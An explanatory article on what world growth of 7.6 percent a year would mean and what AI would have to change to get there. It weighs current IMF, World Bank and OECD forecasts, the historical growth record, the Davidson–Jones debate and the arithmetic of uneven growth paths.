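# Could the world economy grow 7.6 percent a year? What AI would have to do, and how forecasts of AI-driven growth have fared

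## What growth of 7.6 percent a year means

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. The world economy has grown about 3 percent a year in recent decades. Some AI developers and researchers now predict that AI will raise growth to 10 or even 30 percent a year, while many economists expect a much smaller change. A rate of 7.6 percent, at which output triples in 15 years, is a convenient though unofficial benchmark for telling these expectations apart.

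Growth compounds because each year's percentage increase applies to a total that earlier increases have already enlarged. At 7.6 percent a year, output doubles in about nine and a half years, triples in 15 and reaches nine times its starting level in 30. At 3 percent, it rises by about 56 percent in 15 years and takes 37 years to triple. After 15 years, the difference in annual world output between the two growth rates would be about 1.44 times what the world produces in a year now.

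| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 31.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4.7% | 15.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 7.6% | 9.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,620 |

### What the figure counts

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. "Final" means that the flour in a loaf counts once, as part of the price of the bread. World GDP is the sum over all countries. Growth rates normally refer to real GDP, which leaves out any increase that comes from higher prices. That correction is decisive for a yardstick of 7.6 percent, because without it the world economy already grows about that fast. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty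 and publishes forecasts for nearly every country, expects real growth of 3.1 percent and consumer price inflation of 4.7 percent in 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). If consumer prices are a fair stand-in for the prices of everything in GDP, the money value of world output is growing by about 8 percent a year, and more than half of that comes from higher prices.

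Total output grows roughly as fast as output per person plus population. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (April 2026) puts 2025 growth at 3.4 percent for world output and 2.5 percent for output per person, so population growth accounts for about 0.9 of a percentage point. If population kept growing at that pace, total growth of 7.6 percent a year would mean growth of about 6.6 percent per person. After 15 years, output per person would be about 2.6 times today's level, while total output would be three times today's.

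### Two growth rates for one world

To add up countries' output, statisticians usually convert it into a common currency in one of two ways. The first is to use market exchange rates. But a haircut or a bus ride costs far less in Delhi than in New York, and market rates do little to reflect the difference because such services aren't traded across borders. Market rates therefore understate how much people in poorer countries make and use. The second way is to use purchasing power parity (PPP), a set of conversion rates that correct for differences in price. PPP gives poorer countries more weight, and because those countries have lately grown faster, it also gives a higher figure for world growth.

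The World Bank's June forecast, *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), shows how much the choice of weights matters. It puts world growth in 2025 at 2.9 percent at market exchange rates and 3.5 percent with PPP weights. Advanced economies grew by 1.8 percent that year and developing ones by 4.4 percent. Those two rates average 2.9 percent if advanced economies have about 58 percent of the weight, and 3.5 percent if they have about 35 percent. These shares are rough, since the weights within each group change too.

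This matters because most predictions of AI-driven growth concern rich countries. If developing economies kept growing at 4.4 percent a year and AI sped up only the advanced ones, the advanced economies would need to grow by about 10 percent a year for world growth to reach 7.6 percent at market exchange rates. With PPP weights, they would need to grow by 13 or 14 percent. A forecast of 7.6 percent growth for the United States is therefore a much weaker claim than the same forecast for the world.

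### Where growth stands now

The IMF uses PPP weights for its headline figure and prints a separate table at market exchange rates. In October 2026 it estimated world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Xinhua. The World Bank uses market exchange rates for its headline figure and gives the PPP figure in a memorandum line. The World Bank (2026) forecast growth of 2.5 percent for 2026, which would be the lowest since the pandemic began, and 2.8 percent for 2027, which is 0.4 of a point below the average of the 2010s. The most recent official forecast, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, is for 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.3 percent in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The OECD customarily uses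 PPP weights, so its figures are comparable with the IMF's headline figures but not the World Bank's.

| Forecast | Weights | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, December 2026 | PPP | – | 3.2 | 3.3 | Xinhua |
| IMF, October 2026 | PPP | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 | Xinhua |
| World Bank, June 2026 | PPP | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 | World Bank |
| World Bank, June 2026 | Market rates | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | World Bank |
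| IMF, April 2026 | Market rates | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | IMF |

The institutions' growth forecasts nearly agree when they weight countries the same way. Different weights explain most of the gap between the World Bank's 2.5 percent and the OECD's 3.2 percent. Timing explains part of the rest, since forecasters had half a year more data by December.

A jump to 7.6 percent would be large even compared with the estimated effect of closing a major oil route. In 2026 a war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF estimated that the closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adjusted, but that rerouted oil, extra production elsewhere and drawn-down stocks reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. Its growth forecast for 2026 moved only from 3.3 percent in January to 3.1 in April, 3.0 in July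 (IMF, *Press Briefing Transcript*, 2026) and 3.1 again in October. Going from 3.1 to 7.6 percent would be a rise of 4.5 points, five times the estimated loss without adjustment, and the faster growth would have to last for 15 years.

AI already contributes to world growth, though mostly through spending on it. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, called the boom in AI infrastructure a "demand shock, an investment shock" that is keeping world growth at around 3 percent despite expensive energy, according to Business Standard's *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits* (2026). Building data centres adds to GDP in the year they are built, whether or not anyone later uses them well. The predictions of large gains are about that later use, which is still limited. The OECD finds that fewer than one person in ten uses AI intensively at work every day,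 and that most firms with AI have yet to reorganise around it.

Forecasts for a year or two ahead reflect wars and rebounds as well as the underlying trend. To measure the trend, economists estimate potential growth, the fastest pace an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. In the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm estimate that world potential growth fell from 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s to 2.8 percent in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent in the 2020s. Developing economies slowed too, from 5.9 percent in the 2000s to an expected 4.1 percent in this decade. At 2.2 percent a year, world output would be only 39 percent higher in 15 years.

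That last estimate may be too low. It comes from a 2024 study whose figures from 2022 onward are projections, and the World Bank's own market-rate figures show world growth of 2.8 or 2.9 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025. Economies may have grown faster than they could sustain, or the projection may have been too low. Either way, an AI boom would start from a trend of between 2 and 3 percent, which shows no sign of rising on its own.

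### Thinking in levels

Percentages this small are hard to feel. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting from the other end: decide first how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and only then work out the yearly rate that this implies. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years has committed to growth of 4.7 percent a year. Someone who says 16.6 percent has committed to a tenfold increase, and to a hundredfold one if it goes on for another 15 years. (Moll and Imas write "200%" for twice as rich. In the more common usage a *rise* of 200 percent is a tripling, which is what 7.6 percent produces, so it pays to check which is meant.)

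The exercise helps interpret the predictions that Moll and Imas collect. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, which would make the economy four to eight times as large after 15 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that the coming decade could bring growth of 30 percent a year and beyond. Ten years of growth at 30 percent would multiply output almost fourteen times.

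Moll and Imas bet that people who started from the level of output would name much lower growth rates. That seems likely, but they offer no survey to support it, and surprise at a large number isn't evidence that the number is wrong. Starting from levels is still useful because forecasters then have to say what the tripled output would consist of, where it would be made, and who would buy it. It also shows that if growth stays ordinary for the first few years, it has to exceed 7.6 percent in later years to reach the same tripling.

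### Where growth comes from

To say what AI would have to change, one needs a way of dividing growth among its causes. The standard one is growth accounting, which economists have used since the 1950s. It fits in one line:

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth rate of output, $g_K$ that of capital (machines, buildings, software, data centres) and $g_L$ that of labour (hours worked). The weight $\alpha$ is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, usually put at about one-third, and workers receive the rest. $g_A$ is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. The result includes the effects of better technology and better management,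 as well as any measurement errors.

Kose and Stamm's figures illustrate the formula. They expect TFP growth of about 0.8 percent a year in the 2020s, down from 1.4 percent in the 2000s, and they attribute more than 40 percent of the slowdown in potential growth to that decline. With potential growth at 2.2 percent, capital and labour together must supply the other 1.4 points. For example, labour growth of 1 percent and capital growth of 2.2 percent would be enough, because two-thirds of 1 plus one-third of 2.2 is 1.4.

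Automation can affect several terms in this sum, the most straightforward being TFP. If AI lets the same people produce more with the same equipment, $g_A$ rises while the improvement spreads, then falls back. A 10 percent gain that takes ten years to spread adds about one percentage point a year to growth for those ten years and nothing afterwards. According to the World Bank, most American estimates of AI's effect describe a one-time boost like this, spread over roughly a decade.

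A deeper change would be a rise in $\alpha$, capital's share. Firms can use this year's output to build more machines but not more workers, so each added machine is worth less when there are too few workers to run it. This is why accumulating capital has never been enough to keep growth high. When machines take over tasks that people used to do, capital's share rises and output depends less on slow-growing labour. At a capital share of one-third, an extra point of TFP growth eventually yields one and a half points of output growth, because the added output pays for added capital. At a share of two-thirds it yields three points, and in the formula the yield rises without limit as the share approaches one. Moll and Imas likewise explain that automation weakens diminishing returns and removes labour as the bottleneck. They show that an ordinary undergraduate growth model can produce explosive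 growth from numbers that look reasonable, but they doubt that the real economy will meet the model's assumptions.

AI could also do research. Each year's improvements, including those to AI itself, would then help produce the next year's, so the rise in $g_A$ would not be temporary.

The main views of AI and growth differ on how far these terms will move and how soon. The most cautious view is that AI will add less than two percentage points a year to growth, because it will make only a limited share of tasks much cheaper and firms will adopt it slowly. Others expect AI to become extremely capable but growth to rise only to around 5 percent, held back by whatever people and machines still cannot supply in quantity. The boldest view is that AI will replace labour so widely, in research as well as in production, that growth will pass 7.6 percent and keep accelerating.

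## How fast the world and its fastest-growing countries have grown

World output has not grown by as much as 7.6 percent in any year of the World Bank's annual series, which begins in 1961. Growth averaged less than 5 percent even in the best 15-year run. A few countries have grown faster than 7.6 percent for two decades or more, but they started out poor and could copy richer countries. Economists disagree about how much this record should limit expectations of growth from AI.

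### Two thousand years of world growth

Most long-run figures are based on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. His *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) estimated the world's population and output at eleven dates between the year 1 and 2001, using PPP weights. For later years, the table below uses the World Bank's figures at market exchange rates, as reprinted in Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*.

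| Period | World output, % a year | Population, % a year | Output per person, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90 | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
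| 2001–2023 (market rates) | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Before 1700 the world economy grew by about 0.2 percent a year at best, and most of that was population growth. Between 1500 and 1700, output per person rose by about 3 percent over a 70-year lifetime, too little for anyone to notice. From 1700 to 1820 the world economy grew by about 0.5 percent a year, still mostly because there were more people. Output per person began to rise noticeably only in the 19th century, slowly until 1870 and then by 1.3 percent a year until the First World War.

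The world economy grew faster between 1950 and 1973 than in any comparable period before or since. Output tripled in those 23 years; at 7.6 percent a year it would have tripled in 15. The boom was broad. In Maddison's figures, Latin America grew by 5.4 percent a year, Western Europe and the Soviet Union by 4.8, and Africa by 4.4, while Japan grew almost twice as fast as any of them. Even with every region booming at once, the world average stayed just under 5 percent. World output did not triple again until 2010.

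### How far to trust the early figures

Maddison warned that before 1820 the documentation is weaker and "the element of conjecture bigger". For example, he put Chinese output per person at exactly 600 dollars (in 1990 prices) in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, so his estimate of China's growth over that period is just an estimate of its population growth. By his estimates, the population fell from 160 million to 138 million in the 17th century and then nearly tripled by 1820. That rebound accounts for 45 percent of the increase in world output between 1700 and 1820. If the Chinese population figures are wrong, the apparent acceleration of world growth in the 18th century is wrong too.

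Tupy, a writer on economic history, recalls that some critics called such numbers educated guesses and others called them "fictions, as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". Comparing output across countries and centuries is also difficult because researchers have to value everything at the prices of some reference year, and a basket of goods from 1990 has little in common with what people bought in 1700. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* examines how the choice of reference year biases estimates of historical incomes.

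Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations for the years before 1820, while the 2023 version, which his successors maintain, has nearly 2,800, according to Our World in Data. The added data did not change the broad picture. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), a summary of the new version, dates the acceleration of the world economy to the years after 1820. It puts the rise in output per person from 1820 to 2020 at 1,271 percent, which is nearly a fourteenfold increase, or 1.3 percent a year.

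Even without guesses about medieval incomes, we can show that growth must once have been far slower. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in the 1990s that people need a minimum of food and shelter to stay alive, which sets a floor under past incomes. Maddison puts world output per person in 1820 at 667 dollars. If it had grown at 1.3 percent a year for the previous two centuries as well, it would have been about 50 dollars in 1620, too little to live on. So growth in output per person was close to zero for most of history. We can't tell from the early data whether it then rose gradually or in one jump.

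### The record years

The annual figures are much more reliable. In Worldometer's copy of the World Bank series, which runs from 1962 to 2023, growth exceeded 6 percent in only three years: 1964 (6.57 percent), 1973 (6.40) and 2021 (6.35). The year 2021 hardly belongs on the list, because much of that growth was recovery from the pandemic. Output had fallen by 2.9 percent in 2020, and in 2021 it was only 3.3 percent above its 2019 level, which is growth of about 1.6 percent a year.

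Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth*, which covers 1961 to 2024, gives the same record year and an average growth rate of 3.46 percent. Growth in 2025 was 2.9 percent at market rates, according to the World Bank's forecast. No year has therefore come within a percentage point of 7.6 percent. Growth passed 5 percent in eleven years. Nine of them were between 1962 and 1973, and the other two, 1976 and 2021, each followed a very weak year.

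Growth would have to average 7.6 percent a year over 15 years, which is harder than reaching that rate in a single year. The fastest 15-year growth in the series was from 1961 to 1976, when world output roughly doubled, growing an average of 4.7 percent a year.

### Countries that grew by 7 percent or more

Some countries have sustained growth rates that the world economy has not. *The Growth Report* (2008), by the Commission on Growth and Development, a group of policymakers and economists, lists 13 economies that had grown by an average of 7 percent a year or more for at least 25 years since 1950. Nine are in East and Southeast Asia: China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. The others are Botswana, Brazil, Malta and Oman. The commission rejected the word "miracles" for them, arguing that such growth can be explained and that other countries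 could repeat it.

Its threshold of 7 percent a year is a little below this yardstick. At that rate, output grows 2.8-fold in 15 years and 5.4-fold in 25. South Korea kept up that average from 1960 to 2001, which multiplied its output at least sixteenfold. The table gives Maddison's growth rates for total output in Japan and China and, for comparison, in two countries that were already rich.

| Output growth, % a year | 1870–1913 | 1913–1950 | 1950–1973 | 1973–2001 |
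|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2.4 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| China | 0.6 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| United States | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Japan's postwar boom is the clearest case of a large economy growing faster than 7.6 percent a year. From 1950 to 1973, its output grew by an average of 9.3 percent a year, reaching nearly eight times its 1950 level. Growth then fell to less than a third of that rate.

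China's case depends more on whose figures one uses. Maddison's estimates are lower than the official ones, and by his count China averaged 6.7 percent from 1973 to 2001, which would just miss the commission's threshold. Economists are still revising the numbers, and Our World in Data calls the economist Harry Wu's reconstruction of Chinese growth since 1950 the most important new work on the recent period. Even on Maddison's lower estimate, China grew exceptionally fast, with output rising sixfold in 28 years.

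Rapid growth in one country has never been enough to make the whole world grow as fast. Japan supplied about a tenth of the increase in world output between 1950 and 1973, and China supplied 18 percent of the increase between 1973 and 2001. For world growth to reach 7.6 percent, most of the large economies would have to grow as fast as Japan or China did, and at the same time.

### Why poor countries can grow faster than rich ones

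Almost all these economies were catching up with richer ones. Maddison estimates that Japanese output per person rose from 20 percent of the American level in 1950 to 69 percent in 1973. China's rose from 5 percent in 1973 to 13 percent in 2001, when it was still much further behind than Japan was at the end of its boom.

A country far behind the leaders has sources of growth that they lack. It can buy or copy machines, crop varieties and factory methods that others spent decades inventing, so $g_A$ in the growth formula can be much higher than the rate at which new technology is being invented anywhere. Investment also raises output more where equipment is scarce, since the first lorry or power line adds more than the tenth one does. If a country saves enough for its capital stock to grow by 12 percent a year, capital alone contributes four percentage points of annual growth at the usual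 one-third weight.

The third source is the movement of workers out of farming. Suppose half of a country's workers farm and produce one unit each, while the other half work in towns and produce four units each. If one in every hundred workers moves from farm to town each year, and neither technology nor the number of workers changes, total output rises by 1.2 percent in the first year.

All three sources of growth weaken as a country gets richer. Once it uses the best available methods, it has to wait for new ones or invent them. As equipment becomes plentiful, each addition yields less, while the cost of maintaining and replacing the total stock keeps growing. And in the richest countries only a few workers in a hundred still farm, so hardly any are left to move into other work.

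Growth in the leading economies fits this account. Across Maddison's five periods since 1820, American growth was highest between 1820 and 1870, when it averaged 4.2 percent a year. Immigration and large families were adding 2.8 percent a year to the population, and output per person grew by only 1.3 percent a year. To grow by 7.6 percent a year, a rich country would therefore need a source of growth that no leading economy has yet had for long.

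### How quickly fast growth fades

Fast growth seldom lasts, even in countries that still have much catching up to do. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) tested the common assumption that China and India would keep growing as they had. They used the Penn World Table, a standard international dataset, to calculate growth in output per person by decade for up to 142 countries, and checked how well growth in one decade predicted growth in the next.

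A country's growth in one decade predicted very little about its growth in the next. The correlation between the two was 0.24 to 0.36, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, so growth in one decade accounted for only 6 to 13 percent of the differences between countries in the following decade. With two decades in between, the correlation was 0.15 in one comparison and slightly negative in the other. Averaging over 20 years to smooth out booms and recessions gave correlations of up to 0.46 between neighbouring periods. Growth therefore isn't completely random, but most of a country's lead is usually gone within ten years.

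Pritchett and Summers call this regression to the mean. Their simplest equation predicts a country's growth in the 2000s by multiplying its growth in the 1990s by about 0.2 and adding 2.3 percentage points. A country whose output per person had been growing by 9 percent a year, as China's had, would be expected to grow by about 4.1 percent a year in the next decade and 3 percent in the one after. Across countries, growth per person has averaged 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, so they call two more decades at 9 percent "an extraordinary tail event". World growth of 7.6 percent, or about 6.6 percent per person, would also be more than two standard deviations above the average for a single country.

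Growth in developing countries often changes abruptly from one pace to another, and the paper finds that fast growers are much more likely to drop to a lower pace than to jump to a higher one. When growth declines, it more often falls by a lot at once than by a little each year. China has so far slowed less than the simple equation implies. But the IMF's January forecast for its growth in 2026 was 4.5 percent, according to Trading Economics, which is still about half the rate that forecasters were tempted to extrapolate.

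Pritchett and Summers compare countries with one another and find that a country's growth rarely stays far from the common average. A technology that every country could use might raise the average itself, which their method could not detect in advance. Their results are therefore a good reason to doubt that one country's AI boom would last just because it had begun, but a weaker reason to doubt that growth everywhere could move to a higher level, as it did after 1820.

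### Does history point to steady growth or to acceleration?

Whether such a shift is likely depends partly on which period of history one extrapolates from. Davidson (2021) wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether economic history ruled out growth of 30 percent a year this century. The report compares two trends.

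The first trend is that the leading economies have grown steadily. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and none of them permanently changed the long-run rate. Anyone who extrapolates from this record will expect AI to keep growth near that rate rather than multiply it.

Over a much longer span, though, growth has accelerated. In the data Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Simple curves fitted to this series, if extended, reach 30 percent within a few decades. For the near future, Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend, because its data are newer and better. Davidson gives the acceleration more weight the further ahead the forecast is.

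The dates are somewhat doubtful. By Maddison's figures, world growth was only about 0.1 percent a year in the 17th century, long after it had supposedly passed 0.3 percent, and it didn't average more than 3 percent over any of his periods until after 1950. Growth has also been slower since 1973 than it was during the postwar boom. Part of the acceleration came from population growth, which rose from 0.3 percent a year in 1500–1820 to 1.9 percent after 1950 and has since fallen below 1 percent. The acceleration stopped half a century ago, so extrapolating it is hard to justify unless AI can restart whatever was driving it.

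Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who reviewed Davidson's report, objected to the argument that growth, having risen tenfold from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, might rise tenfold again to 30 percent. The ratio depends on the starting rate, which nobody knows well. If growth started at 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning 300 percent a year would have a precedent. If it started at zero, the ratio is infinite. The gain in percentage points is about three in every case. Jones therefore argued that there is a historical precedent for adding three points to growth, but not for adding nearly thirty.

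He also considered what 30 percent annual growth would mean in practice. It would make people about 700 times as rich in 25 years (Jones rounded this to a thousand). By comparison, the average American today has perhaps 100 times the income needed for bare survival. The world would have to replace its airports, power stations and factories with vastly better ones every few years, despite objections from many of the people who owned or worked in the old ones.

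Davidson conceded that the ratio is sensitive and that he should rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600, when growth had already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. One says that another tenfold rise is possible. The other replies that growth has only ever risen by about 0.3 of a percentage point, and that 3 percent growth would be absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist would have been right. To avoid arbitrarily tiny starting figures, Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that societies kept up while their output doubled several times.

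The story of 1600 is a fair warning against dismissing a number because it sounds absurd. It is much weaker as a forecasting rule, because Davidson picked the date knowing what came next. An economist in 1973 who had watched growth rise from 1.8 to 4.9 percent and expected it to rise by the same ratio again would have predicted about 13 percent, but growth fell to 3 percent.

The two ways of counting differ less for the more modest figure of 7.6 percent. Going from 3 to 7.6 percent would multiply growth by 2.5. World growth has risen by about that factor twice, from 0.9 to 2.1 percent around 1870 and from 1.8 to 4.9 percent around 1950, although the second rise owed much to postwar rebuilding and catching up. The increase would be 4.6 percentage points, which equals the entire rise from the 1500–1820 average to the postwar peak, and that rise took more than a century. Growth of 7.6 percent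 would be unprecedented for the world as a whole, but it wouldn't require the leap beyond all past experience that Jones objected to.

The world could also grow much faster if other countries just caught up with today's leaders. Maddison estimated that American output per person was 4.6 times the world average in 2001, so raising everyone to that level would have more than quadrupled world output. Davidson described a more extreme version to Jones, in which advanced AI lets everyone consume as much as people who spend a million dollars a year do now. That would raise world output per person about a hundredfold.

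Jones replied that this was different from the usual argument about AI and growth, and faced a different obstacle. Most countries don't fully use the technology that already exists, and economists generally blame weak property rights, corruption and conflict. He had seen no account of how AI would fix any of these, though he granted that faster growth would be within reach if it did. Davidson answered that differences in skill also explain part of the gap between countries, and that advanced AI could supply expert skills fairly directly. Skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn high salaries, which he took as a sign that skill is one of the things those countries are short of.

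## Steady and uneven growth towards the same total

The 7.6 percent a year at which world output would triple in 15 years is an average, as was Japan's 9.3 percent a year between 1950 and 1973. No economy grows at the same rate for that long. Output could still triple if growth stayed ordinary for a decade and then surged, if it rose a little each year, or if there was a crash along the way. These paths would look very different in the first few years.

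### Four ways to triple output

Output triples when the yearly growth factors (1.03 for growth of 3 percent, 0.97 for a fall of 3 percent) multiply to 3. The table shows four such paths, with today's annual output set to 1. The last column shows total world output over the 15 years.

| Path | Growth per year | Output after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Sum over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
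| Steady | 7.6% every year | 1.44 | 2.08 | 3.00 | 28.3 |
| Late surge | 3% for ten years, then 17.4% for five | 1.16 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 23.0 |
| Even rise | 3% in the first year, rising to 12.3% in the last | 1.24 | 1.78 | 3.00 | 25.5 |
| Early recession | −3% in the first year, then 8.4% | 1.34 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 27.2 |

The late surge is the most extreme case. Growth would stay at its present 3 percent a year for the first ten years, multiplying output by 1.34. Output would then have to grow by a further factor of 2.23 in the last five years, which takes growth of about 17.4 percent a year.

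On the evenly rising path, growth increases by about two-thirds of a percentage point every year. It would pass the world record of 6.57 percent in the seventh year and reach double digits in the twelfth. A single year of minus 3 percent growth would raise the rate needed in the other fourteen years only from 7.6 to 8.4 percent, no matter when it came.

The timing of growth does affect how well people live in the meantime. Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, point out that timing makes no difference to the total change over a fixed period, but that an economy is better off if the growth comes early. In the table, cumulative output is almost a fifth lower with the late surge than with steady growth, a difference of 5.3 times today's annual output.

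### What swings cost

Uneven growth also leads to a smaller total than steady growth with the same average rate, purely because of arithmetic. If growth alternates between plus 20.6 and minus 5.4 percent, the average is 7.6 percent, but output compounds at only about 6.8 percent a year because each fall applies to a total that the previous rise has enlarged. Starting from 100, output rises to 120.6 and then drops to 114.1, while two years of steady 7.6 percent growth would have taken it to 115.8. After 15 years at 6.8 percent, output is 2.7 times its starting level rather than three times.

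A short piece of algebra gives the size of the loss. If growth is $m+s$ in one year and $m-s$ in the next, output over the two years grows by a factor of

$$(1+m+s)(1+m-s) = (1+m)^2 - s^2$$

The swing costs $s^2$ over two years, or roughly half of that per year. For longer and less regular sequences the corresponding rule is

$$\text{compound growth} \approx \text{average growth} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$$

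where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the yearly rates, the average squared distance from their mean. In the example every year lies 13 points from the mean, so the variance is 0.13 squared, or 0.0169. Half of that is about 0.8 of a percentage point.

The loss from uneven growth depends on the square of the swings, so it is tiny for ordinary ones. If world growth typically strays two percentage points from its average, the loss is 0.02 of a point a year. Even on the late-surge path, where the yearly rates average 7.8 percent, the loss is only 0.2 of a point, small enough that anyone forecasting world output can nearly ignore it.

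This calculation, though, holds the average fixed and measures only the loss from swings around it. In real economies, bad years also lower the average, and that has mattered far more.

### Growing rich by shrinking less

Economists usually explain why some countries are rich by asking what made them grow fast. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, the published version of their study, ask instead what happened in the years when output per person fell. They split long-run growth into two parts:

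$$g = f_{+}\,g_{+} + f_{-}\,g_{-}$$

Here $f_{+}$ is the share of years in which output per person grew, and $g_{+}$ is its average growth in those years. The terms $f_{-}$ and $g_{-}$ are the same measures for the years in which it shrank, so $g_{-}$ is negative. The first product is the contribution of the years of growth, and the second is that of the years of decline.

Broadberry and Wallis apply the formula to 142 countries since 1950, to 18 countries in Europe, North America and Australasia since 1820, and to four European countries as far back as 1270. The table gives three of their comparisons. The poorest countries are those with less than $2,000 per person in 2000, and the richest those with more than $20,000 (both in 2005 dollars).

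| Output per person | Years of growth | Contribution of growing | Contribution of shrinking | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest countries, 1950–2011 | 63% | 2.48 | −1.63 | 0.85 |
| Richest countries, 1950–2011 | 84% | 3.19 | −0.37 | 2.83 |
| 18 countries, 1820–1870 | about 67% | 2.47 | −1.08 | 1.40 |
| 18 countries, 1950–2008 | about 88% | 2.72 | −0.16 | 2.55 |
| Britain, 1700–1750 | 52% | 1.48 | −1.33 | 0.15 |
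| Britain, 1750–1800 | 54% | 1.34 | −0.91 | 0.43 |

In years when their economies grew, poor countries grew at least as fast as rich ones, by about 3.9 percent in the poorest group and 3.8 percent in the richest. These rates come from dividing the growing years' contribution to average growth by their share of all years. But the poorest countries shrank in 37 percent of years, by an average of about 4.4 percent, while the richest shrank in 16 percent of years, by an average of about 2.3 percent. Shrinking explains 64 percent of the gap in long-run growth between the two groups.

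The 18 countries followed the same pattern as they became rich. Their growth rose from 1.40 to 2.55 percent a year, and 79 percent of that improvement came from their economies shrinking less. Growth in their good years slowed. Britain is the most surprising case, because the Industrial Revolution began there in the second half of the 18th century. British output per person grew by 2.85 percent in a typical good year before 1750 and by 2.47 percent afterwards. The whole improvement in British growth came from bad years becoming milder and slightly rarer.

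Broadberry and Wallis offer a political explanation for this: countries whose institutions kept the peace and passed power on by agreed rules had fewer collapses. They argue against new technology as the cause. Steady invention could have turned small declines into small gains, but it would also have raised growth in the good years, when growth in fact fell. They also find that the shift out of farming, population change and government efforts to smooth the business cycle explain little.

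The shares are approximate for two reasons. First, errors in the early annual estimates create false rises and falls, so better data alone would make both growing and shrinking seem to fade over time. Second, the decline in the depth of bad years is less certain than the decline in their number. In *Dating business cycles in the United Kingdom, 1700–2010*, Broadberry, Chadha and colleagues (2023) count whole contractions rather than single years of falling output per person, and find that contractions became less frequent but remained as persistent and costly as before.

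Rich countries can no longer raise their average growth much by shrinking less. Shrinking lowered the richest group's growth by 0.37 of a percentage point a year, so eliminating recessions would add less than half a point. The world has even less to gain, because growth in some countries partly offsets recessions in others. For the world economy to grow 7.6 percent a year, AI would have to raise growth in good years well above its usual rate, which is not mainly how rich countries got rich over the last two centuries.

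### Rebounds that look like booms

Broadberry and Wallis also find that faster growth in good years tends to come with faster shrinking in bad years. From 1910 to 1950, which included two world wars and the Great Depression, growth in good years rose almost everywhere, but the falls in bad years deepened just as much and long-run growth hardly improved. A single year of rapid growth is therefore weak evidence of a boom, because it is often a recovery from a slump.

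The pandemic is the clearest recent case. Most of the near-record growth in 2021 was a recovery of lost output, as workers went back to existing restaurants, factories and airports. Output that year was still nearly 3 percent lower than it would have been after two ordinary years of 3 percent growth.

The world economy could grow 7.6 percent in a year without any change in technology, just by recovering from a recession. If its trend growth were 3 percent and it shrank by 1.4 percent one year, it would grow 7.6 percent the next year if it returned fully to trend.

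Measuring growth from the prior peak, the highest level output had previously reached, removes most of the illusion created by rebounds. By this measure, growth in 2021 was 3.3 percent instead of 6.35 percent. Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill use the same rule for US output per person in their bet on AI-driven growth, whose terms appear in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. Without the rule, a full recovery the year after a 13 percent fall would count as growth of about 15 percent.

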